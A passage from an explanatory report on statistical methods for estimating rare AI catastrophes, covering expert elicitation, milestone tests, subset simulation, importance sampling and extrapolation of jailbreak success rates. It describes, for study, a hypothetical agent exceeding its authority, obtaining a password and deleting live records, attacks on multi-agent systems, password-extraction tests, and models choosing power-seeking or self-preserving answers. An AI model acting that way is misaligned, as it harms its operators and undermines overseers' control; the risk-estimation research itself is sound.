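About nine-tenths of this estimate comes from the two numbers the analyst chose, and the rest from the records. New data would correct it slowly, since even if ε is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 AI incidents include no exceptional one. Perrier demonstrates the calculation on a simulated delivery business, so the example is not evidence that the borrowed data resemble those of a real AI system.

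Records can also make c look too high, because people report accidents more reliably than near misses. Paté-Cornell's group studied anaesthesia accidents using anonymous reports by Australian anaesthetists, and assumed that doctors reported only about 10% of most kinds of problem. The reports included 80 disconnected breathing circuits. If one of these had killed the patient, and doctors reported every death, the fatality rate calculated from the reports would be 1 in 80, when the true rate would be about 1 in 800.

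Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem with cybercrime, because attackers mostly reveal information about successful attacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, common software vulnerability databases usually do not record whether AI played a part, and damage estimates vary widely between sources.

### Asking experts

When records and tests are insufficient, analysts ask experts for probabilities, a practice called expert elicitation. Barrett and colleagues used a protocol in which each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. One model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process can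 take weeks or months.

The quality of the experts' answers varied. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should normally be less certain and give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently overlooking it. Another gave the same estimate regardless of the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. These checks can reveal inconsistent answers, but they can't show whether consistent answers are correct.

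Because experts are scarce, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. With all the factors combined, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Human experts worked on only one of the nine attack models, and the other eight use simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, because the system that estimates the risk is built in the same way as the systems being assessed.

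Safety analysts have long disagreed about whether judgments can be turned into exact probabilities. According to *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025), most academics now accept such probabilities if analysts use them with caution. The paper's experiment used accident reports from the US Chemical Safety Board. One AI agent extracted the precursors from each report, and a second read them in order and estimated the chance of a major accident after each one. Over 90 reports, the estimate rose by about 8 percentage points per precursor.

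The experiment is weak evidence that such numbers are accurate. The researchers compared the second agent's estimates only with those of two of the paper's authors, on ten other reports that they had also used to refine the agents. The average difference was less than 0.08. Every report was about an accident that happened, so an agent that always answered 100% would have been right each time. To estimate c, the researchers would also have needed cases in which the same precursors occurred and no accident followed.

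Some surveys ask for the probability of catastrophe directly, without considering a precursor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk. For 18 of them, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. These separate figures don't give a single probability of catastrophe, because that depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were all aspects of the same event, it could be as low as 10%.

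Experts can improve if they learn how their earlier estimates turned out, but this works poorly for rare events. Suppose an expert gives each of 1,000 precursors a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. There is a 37% chance that none of them ends in catastrophe, in which case the expert would see no sign of the error. Experts are more useful for questions whose answers someone can check, such as how often a reviewer misses a bad command. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing individual numbers in a risk model with the results of controlled trials, such as those measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

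### Scenarios that nobody has listed

All these methods assume the analyst knows which paths lead from the precursor to catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find new paths. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. An agency would then combine and publish the estimates and produce the next story. A new story can move some risk from u into a·c in P(C) = a·c + u, because it describes a path on which analysts can look for precursors.

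Carpenter and colleagues draw on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium-137 from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. They also use a mathematical model to argue that, under its assumptions, counting imagined events as well as observed ones gives better estimates than counting observed events alone. One assumption is that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it.

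The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. Given the attack's location and the wind, insurers can add up the buildings and workers they cover in the affected area. They are not asked to estimate how likely the attack is, and they have no similar data for doing so.

Detail makes a scenario's losses easier to estimate but its probability harder to interpret. The chance of that exact bomb on that corner is close to zero, but an analyst needs the total chance of all similar attacks. People may also find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although adding details cannot make it more probable. The method therefore seems more useful for discovering paths than for estimating c.

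### How uncertainty in c affects the result

Suppose the company has observed 100 precursors in its 10 million runs, so a is 1 in 100,000. If precursors are independent, the standard error of the count is about its square root, 10, so the company knows a to within about 10%. Experts put c somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100.

| Value of c | a·c | Average number of catastrophes in the next billion runs |
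|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, the experts' lowest | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000, the middle of their range | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100, their highest | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 in 100, the limit from 100 harmless precursors | 3 in 10 million | 300 |

The experts' highest value for c is 10,000 times their lowest, so a·c is uncertain by the same factor. Counting more precursors would hardly help, because 10,000 of them would cut the error in a from 10% to 1% but leave the range for c just as wide. The experts' estimates also lower the upper limit on c by only a factor of three compared with the record alone.

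The estimate also depends on which number the analyst picks from the range. If the analyst treats each power of ten as equally likely, the median of c is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 in 900. An analyst who wants the expected number of catastrophes should use the mean. But about 90% of the mean comes from values of c above 1 in 1,000, so it depends mostly on the top of the experts' range.

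The way analysts combine experts' estimates can matter as much. If one expert says 1 in a million and another says 1 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues pick one expert at random for each simulated result and use that expert's estimates for all the factors. This keeps each expert's estimates together, but for a single factor the mean of the simulated results is the ordinary average, which in this example comes almost entirely from the more pessimistic expert.

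Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation for models with many uncertain factors. A computer draws a value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. This shows how the uncertainties combine, but it adds no data about AI. Touzet and colleagues write that the method can compensate for scarce data, but they also warn that poor inputs give poor results.

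### Whether to report a range or an upper bound

Murray and colleagues argue for reporting numbers because others can check them. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders know to review it. A prediction of "significant" damage is harder to prove wrong. An upper bound can also be compared with a safety limit, such as the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

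Even a wide range can settle some decisions. If the payment company accepts a risk of 1 catastrophe in a million runs, every value in the table is low enough. If its limit is 1 in a billion, some values in the range are above the limit and others are below it, and the company learns that it should spend its next month on drills rather than on counting more precursors. For high-stakes decisions, Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for a set of risk curves. Each curve gives the probability that harm will exceed various levels, and the spread between the curves shows how much the experts or data sources disagree.

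Such numbers can also mislead. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and Jackson and colleagues add that a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The term "upper bound" is especially easy to misread, because in this example it is the highest value that a few experts found plausible, and it covers only a·c. The clean record is consistent with an uncovered risk u of 2 in 10 million, which is twice the top of the experts' range for a·c.

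An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. If an analyst multiplies the worst plausible values for four barriers, and each value is ten times too high, the result is 10,000 times too high. Averages can instead understate the risk. Barrett and colleagues asked experts how uncertain they were about average damage, and acknowledge that this may not capture rare, extreme losses well. They suggest modelling these losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

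How good the numbers have to be depends on their use. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a safety limit may require upper bounds, while rough estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first. A company that publishes an upper bound should also publish the bound from its clean record. If the payment company reports 1 in 10 million alongside the 3 in 10 million from its clean record, readers can see that the difference comes from expert judgment.

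## Multiplying the success rates of successive steps

In the payment company's logs, the agent exceeds its authority in 1 run in 1,000, obtains the password in 1 in 20 of those, and then issues the delete command in 1 in 50. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of all runs that contain a delete command:

1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000,000

The same works for any event that requires several steps in order. For steps M1, M2 and M3,

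P(M1, M2 and M3) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1 and M2)

As with a·c, the steps need not be independent. But the product can be wrong if an analyst measures a step's success rate in any group other than the runs that completed all the earlier steps, for example in test runs that start halfway through the task.

### Why stages need fewer samples

Suppose an event happens in 1 run in a million, and a tester wants to estimate its rate with an error of about 10%. That takes about 100 events, or about 100 million runs. Nearly all of these runs fail early and provide no information about the later steps.

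Suppose the event consists of six stages, each with a 1 in 10 success rate, and the tester can start runs at any stage. With 5,400 independent runs per stage, the error is about 4% for each estimated success rate and about 10% for their product. The total is 32,400 runs, about 3,000 times fewer than before.

Real methods need more samples than this because their samples are not independent. In one example, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 samples for each tenfold drop in probability. At that rate, a 1-in-a-million event would take 120,000 samples, still about 800 times fewer than direct sampling.

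### Splitting and subset simulation

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for particles passing through a material, produces more samples of a late stage by copying the runs that reach it. The payment company could save the state of each of the 500 runs in which the agent had the password, and continue each one 100 times. The 50,000 continuations would contain about 1,000 delete commands, compared with 10 in the original runs. If the 500 runs were much alike, the error in the estimated rate of delete commands would fall from about 30% to about 5%. The improvement would be smaller if most of the risk came from a few of the runs.

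Subset simulation applies the same idea to events without natural stages. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001 for estimating small probabilities of structural failure. Suppose engineers want to know how often a storm makes a bridge sway by more than a metre:

1. They simulate 1,000 random storms and keep the 100 that cause the most sway. If the mildest of these moves the bridge by 20 centimetres, then about 1 storm in 10 causes at least that much.
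2. They make small random changes to the 100 storms, rejecting any change that brings the sway below 20 centimetres, until they have 1,000 storms again. The rules for accepting changes keep the new storms as varied as real storms of that severity.
3. They keep the worst 100 of these, which sets a higher level, and repeat.

If five rounds each keep 1 storm in 10, and 100 of the 1,000 storms in the last group sway the bridge by more than a metre, the estimated probability that a storm sways it that far is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million.

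This requires a score that measures how close a storm came to the limit. For an AI agent, the outcome may be only a yes or no, such as whether it deleted important data. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a yes-or-no outcome can't guide the search, because every run that falls short scores zero.

The ideal score would be the probability, at each point in a run, that the agent will eventually delete the data. But the score at the start of the run is the probability the tester wants to estimate, and calculating it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations in which the agent deletes the data. Even for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Training another model to predict the score doesn't solve the problem,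 because that model would need examples of the deletion to learn from.

### Rare outputs of language models

One solution is to study a behaviour that is already measured by a number, such as the length of a response. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and only the models' responses, so they could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the prompts came from a random process based on another model's vocabulary, the paper describes the probabilities as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

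When no number is available, researchers can construct one. Wang and colleagues estimated how often users would get a model to break its safety policy. They made a score from the internal state of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe, and corrected it with labelled examples. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the event was rare only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, which went as low as 1 in 1,000. When they moved to a different style of attack without refitting the correction, the error rose to about 42%.

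Wang and colleagues also prove that, at 95% confidence, their method's estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. They don't prove a limit on how far the estimate can be too low, though a regulator would worry more about an underestimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) had much better reference values, because earlier researchers had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The event was a small model, with one, two or four layers, ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. A model ranks tokens by giving each a number, so the score was the target token's number minus the highest number among the others.

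Text cannot change in very small steps, so Parulekar and Liu applied the random changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They had to assume a distribution for these activations. Their estimates were less biased than those of the best rival method, but some were far too low where the assumed distribution fitted badly. The rival method tended to overestimate, and it scored better when the comparison penalised underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risk.

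Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, which doesn't require stages. They alter the model so that the event becomes common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. If an altered agent deletes the records in 1 run in 100, and each of those runs is 10,000 times less likely for the original agent, the original's rate is 1 in a million. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The estimate can be much too low if the altered model causes the event in only some of the ways the original could. The largest model in the study has about 2.6 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been shown to work on agents that use real tools for hours.

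### The milestone method for agents

For agents, testers can use the natural steps of a task as stages. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed a milestone method for testing dangerous capabilities. The tester divides a task into ordered milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates.

Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes each 1 time in 10, so its true success rate on the whole task is 1%. With 100 full runs, the standard error of the estimate is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate. Multiplying the pass rates from 100 attempts at each milestone reduces the standard error to 0.43 points. This takes more milestone attempts, about 200 instead of 110, but full runs totaling 200 attempts would still have a standard error of about 0.74 points.

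*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo and had to use a terminal, run Python code and solve logic and maths problems. The researchers did 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting attempts at later milestones from runs that had passed the earlier ones.

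The milestone estimates agreed well with the full runs when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone in the right order. The true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. Grading only the final answer is closer to what matters for safety, because the harm from an attack doesn't depend on the order in which the attacker completed the steps.

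The estimates were too low because agents found routes that the milestones didn't cover. A person can fill in a crossword in many orders, and a programmer can often fix the bugs in a large program in any order, but a milestone test counts only one order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error is probably larger for open-ended tasks.

Agents can also repair early mistakes later. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time on the first try, and would go back and fix half of its failures if the run continued. It would then pass each milestone 55% of the time and complete the whole task about 9% of the time. If a test stops at the first failure, multiplying the measured pass rates gives a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

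AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives evidence that such limits matter. In AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Multiplying success rates compounds the underestimates that tight budgets cause. If a tight budget halves the measured success rate at each of four milestones, the product is 16 times too low.

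Stage tests are still useful for finding out why an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security task in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing information from earlier in the task, but in most cases it had never reached the point where it could do so.

An estimate can also be too high if it leaves out the last steps. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, a 2026 test of attacks on systems of several cooperating agents, the attacks often succeeded at the first agent at least 90% of the time. They usually had consequences further on much less often, at rates from 7.1% to 100%, because later agents reinterpreted the malicious content or asked for evidence before acting on it. An analyst who treated the success rate at the first agent as the risk would have overestimated it by a factor of more than ten in some cases.

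### The expert best-of-N method

If an agent never passes a milestone, the product is zero, which is not a believable estimate. Phuong and colleagues' fallback was to have an expert help the agent and to measure how much help it needed. At each step the agent proposes N possible actions, and software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress. If that is number i, the method treats the step as having a probability of

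1 / (i × (i + 1))

and multiplies these probabilities over all the steps. Picking the first action counts as 1/2, and picking the third counts as 1/12.

The method is a form of importance sampling, because the expert steers the agent toward success and the formula is supposed to correct for the steering. But the formula doesn't use the actual probability of making progress. If nearly every action the agent proposes would work, the factor for that step should be close to 1, yet it can never exceed 1/2. An agent that completes an easy 20-step task every time would score at most about 1 in a million.

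Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks. Its estimates were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true success rates. The method can bring out behaviour that an agent rarely shows on its own, and it works on tasks without clear milestones. But its estimates are unreliable for safety decisions, and the expert has to read several proposals at every step.

### What a failed attempt erases

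Even a correct success rate for one try does not give the risk from an agent that keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the October 2026 preprint mentioned earlier, examines what a clean sheet, an evaluation record with no successes at any milestone, implies about the chance that an agent completes the task within B attempts. One attempt is one try at one milestone.

How the success rates of successive steps combine depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose all progress, because the defenders change the passwords and fix the vulnerability. An agent whose command returns an error message usually loses nothing and can try another. The paper calls these cases full reset and full retention. Tasks with checkpoints fall in between, because a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint it reached.

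Under full reset, the agent has to pass all the milestones in one unbroken series of successes. With ten attempts and four milestones, the series can begin at any attempt from the first to the seventh. Each of the seven starting points gives a chance of success no greater than the product of the four success rates, so the total is at most seven times the product. For k milestones with success rates p1 to pk, the bound is

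P(task completed within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p1 × p2 × … × pk

If each rate is 1 in 10, the agent has at most a 0.07% chance of completing the task within ten attempts. Under full retention, it needs only four successes anywhere among the ten attempts, and the probability is about 1.3%, or 18 times that upper bound.

The bound doesn't assume that attempts are independent, and the agent may remember what it has done, change its approach or get help from a user. But it does depend on three conditions:

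- The agent has to pass every milestone in order. It has no other route, and it keeps no progress that the reset rule says it loses.
- Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's next attempt succeeds with at most the probability that the test measures for that milestone.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

The researchers applied their results to a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

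The calculation extends the rule of three. If the agent's success rate were the same p at every milestone, a record of 40 failures would have a probability of (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives p ≈ 8.8%, the highest rate consistent with the record at 97.5% confidence. The product of four such rates is about 1 in 16,600. Unequal rates consistent with the record give a smaller product.

Under the full-reset bound, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts (B − 3 ≤ 166). The table shows how much this limit depends on the reset rule. The halfway-checkpoint row applies the paper's general bound to a task with a checkpoint after the second milestone.

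| What a failure erases | Largest budget with a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress, by the formula | 169 attempts |
| All progress, by a computer-assisted proof | 185 attempts |
| Progress since a halfway checkpoint | 20 attempts |
| Nothing | 10 attempts |

The computer-assisted proof allows more attempts because the formula counts some starting points that the agent cannot use. An unbroken series can start only at the beginning or after a failure, not in the middle of a partial success.

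The difference between the rules grows quickly with the number of attempts. With 50 attempts, an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time has less than a 0.3% chance of completing the task if it loses all its progress after a failure, and about a 65% chance if it keeps its progress. The 40 failures are consistent with both rules, so they are nearly useless for predicting whether an agent with 50 attempts will succeed unless the tester knows how much progress a failure erases.

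Full retention also requires far more test attempts. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task. This takes about 1,200 test attempts without a success under full reset, and about 16 million under full retention. The researchers prove that, for very small risks, the most efficient design spreads the tests evenly over the milestones that matter and puts almost none on parts of the task that the agent would nearly always finish within its budget.

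Many real agents seem closer to full retention. The payment company's agent still has the password after the company blocks a delete command. In AISI's July incident, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had set up, so progress carried over between runs. A tester who doesn't know which rule applies should assume full retention.

### A hidden factor behind several steps

The third condition is the easiest to break. A **common cause** is a hidden factor that makes several steps or barriers succeed or fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a two-milestone example in which an agent succeeds at everything if a hidden factor is present and fails at everything if it is absent. The factor might be a flaw that the agent can exploit throughout a network.

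Suppose the factor is present 1% of the time. A tester who tries each milestone in separate, fresh runs will measure a 1% success rate on each, and multiplying these gives an estimate of 0.01%. But an agent that passes the first milestone must have the factor, so it always passes the second. The true probability of completing both is 1%, a hundred times the estimate. With four milestones, the product would be 1 in 100 million, but the true probability would still be 1%.

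Such a common cause would also invalidate the certificate based on 40 tests with no successes. If the factor determines the outcome of all four milestones and is present or absent independently in each test, it could be present 8.8% of the time and still be consistent with the test results. The agent would then have an 8.8% chance of completing the task in only four attempts, instead of at most a 1% chance in 169 attempts. The paper connects this to earlier work on testing software components. If the steps can depend on one another in any way, 40 tests of separate milestones give no better bound than 40 runs of the whole task.

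The result is even worse if the factor is the same in all 40 tests, for example because they all use the same badly configured test machine. The 40 failures then amount to one trial, so they rule out almost nothing.

Common causes are usually less extreme. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having its own success probability, which is the same on every attempt. Suppose 10% of company networks are poorly defended, and an agent passes each step of an attack 90% of the time on these networks and 1% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate per step across all networks is 9.9%. Multiplying that average over a four-step attack gives about 1 in 10,400, but the actual success rate is about 1 in 15, with nearly all the successes on the poorly defended networks.

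The tester can avoid this error by measuring each step on the networks where the agent has passed the previous ones. After the first step, 91% of the remaining networks are poorly defended, so the measured rate for the second step rises to 82%, and the product is correct. Multilevel splitting does this automatically, because a copied run keeps whatever hidden factor helped it get that far. Højmark and colleagues start from successful runs, which has the same advantage over starting from a state the tester prepared by hand. But this method can't be used when no run has succeeded.

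### The transport assumption

Applying a test result to an agent in use requires the **transport assumption**, the claim that probabilities measured in tests hold, or are upper limits, in deployment. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, this means that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's real success rates at every point in a real campaign. The audit does not test this assumption, so the paper presents the figures of 169, 185 and 10 attempts as conditional calculations, not as findings about the Gemini models.

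They give several ways the assumption can fail. The prepared states may differ from those an agent reaches by itself, attempts may share a hidden cause, or the agent may get better as it goes along. Preparation could make the measured rate too high or too low. An expert's tidy starting state may be easier to work from than the agent's own half-finished files, in which case the test would overestimate the agent's chance of success. But an agent that has spent an hour on a network knows things about it that a tester may not have included, and could do better than it did in the test.

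The certificate is also valid only if the tester fixes the number of tests at each milestone in advance and certifies nothing if any attempt succeeds. A tester who dismisses a success as a fluke and adds tests until the record looks clean again loses the guarantee. The certificate also does not limit the risk that the agent reaches the harmful outcome without passing the milestones, which is part of the uncovered risk u.

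A developer could check part of the transport assumption by comparing the product of the milestone rates with the success rate of full runs on easier tasks that the agent sometimes completes. When Højmark and colleagues did this and graded only the final answer, the product was too low for most of their tasks. A developer who finds the same should not trust the product on harder tasks, where the agent never succeeds and the comparison is impossible.

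## Extrapolating from frequent events to rare ones

When an agent never passes one of the stages, an analyst can try extrapolation instead of multiplication. The analyst fits a curve or a ratio to events that have happened and uses it to estimate the rate of one that has not.

Extrapolation can refer to two different inferences. One is about the same event at a larger scale, as when a developer who has tested a model on 1,000 requests estimates how it will behave on a billion. The other is about a more severe event, as when a payment company uses how often its agent deletes one wrong file to estimate how often it will destroy all the live records. The second estimate depends on whether the large loss is a bigger version of the small one.

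### Forecasting the same behaviour at a larger scale

If a test contains several instances of a behaviour, the developer can estimate how many to expect in future by multiplying the observed rate by the number of future requests. If it contains none, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, get more information from such a test by measuring how close each request came to producing the behaviour.

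They call each request a query. The **elicitation probability** p of a query is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a model may refuse a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once, so that p is 1 in 10,000. A tester who reads one response will almost certainly see a refusal, and will see the same for a query with a p of 1 in a billion. The two probabilities show that the first query is far more dangerous. The forecast uses them as follows:

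1. The tester measures p for every query in the test.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is about −3.0 when p is 1 in a billion, −1.9 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 0.4 when it is one half. It rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a line through the scores can never lead to a probability above 1.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that the points will lie close to such a line for many distributions.
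4. The tester extends the line. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that 1 query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. The ten highest scores cover roughly the first two rows of the table, and the other rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Elicitation probability of that query |
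|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1.4 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2.1 | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | −1.1 | 5% |
| 1 million | −0.6 | 16% |

Ten points give only a rough estimate of a line's slope. If the true slope were a third lower or higher, the figure for 100,000 queries would be 1.5% or 12% instead of 5%.

The highest p tells a developer how effective the best attack is likely to be. To estimate the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour, the developer needs all the probabilities:

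1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be large even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. With a million independent queries that each have a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, it is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the two base models Anthropic had made them from. For comparison, they made the same forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits one bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

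| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error, highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average log error, share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average log error, chance of at least one instance | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log error is measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50 and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

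Adding test queries improved the line much more than the log-normal fit. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's average error for the highest p by 0.68, or nearly fivefold, and the log-normal error by 0.08. When the researchers forecast the share of queries above a set level, the log-normal fit got worse with more data, because most of the extra queries gave information about typical cases and little about extreme ones.

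The researchers also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. For the highest probability, the line's average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The paper acknowledges that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

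None of the forecasts goes beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which is only a few steps further on a logarithmic scale, but this remains a conjecture because checking it would require generating billions of queries.

### What the forecasts measured

The behaviour that worried the researchers was a model giving useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. Useful instructions can take countless forms, so the paper uses three stand-ins:

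- the probability that the model writes one particular sentence containing the key fact
- the probability of one keyword in that sentence, such as a necessary ingredient, given the words before it
- the share of sampled responses in which the keyword appears anywhere

The researchers can calculate the first two directly from the model's word probabilities, without generating text, so most of the experiments use them, including all those in the table. The probability of one particular sentence leaves out correct answers that are worded differently, so it can be far below the chance of a harmful response. The keyword's probability is higher, but using it assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling whole responses comes closest to measuring the chance of a harmful response, but it takes the most computation. A keyword search of those responses can still count a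 refusal that mentions the ingredient, or miss a correct answer that describes it differently. When Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts stayed accurate, with an average log error of 0.17 for the highest probability.

Even a perfect forecast of how often a model gives useful instructions would cover only one factor of the risk, the precursor rate, which is too low to estimate by counting. Someone would still have to follow the instructions, obtain the materials and get past the police, and c covers those steps.

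### When deployment contains a rare kind of query

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adjust their queries to the model, which breaks this assumption. The method can also fail even if the distributions match, when the test is too small to contain every kind of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built such a case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They gave a model a secret password, told the model never to reveal it, and sent prompts designed to extract it. About 1 prompt in 300 came from an automated search for the most effective wording. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too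 low.

Forecasts were also too low for messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example with a small model.

By contrast, only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. One plausible reason is that a single model wrote all their queries for a substance from a single instruction, so the queries were much alike. Anyone applying the method to deployment will be sampling queries from real users, which are more varied, so a small sample will leave out more.

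Making the test queries resemble deployment queries on average is not enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. If the test leaves out a kind of query that makes up one in a million deployment queries, hardly any statistic will change, but a billion deployment queries will include about a thousand of that kind.

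They argue that no forecaster can extrapolate accurately if a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They therefore train the model so that forecasts about it are more accurate. This cut the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of about three. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

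### Sampling rare outputs instead of extrapolating

Importance sampling from an altered model can replace part of the extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure elicitation probabilities without a keyword, using a second model to classify each response as harmful or not.

They first showed that testing one response per query can miss harmful behavior and differences between models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models with safety training. When each model gave its single most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

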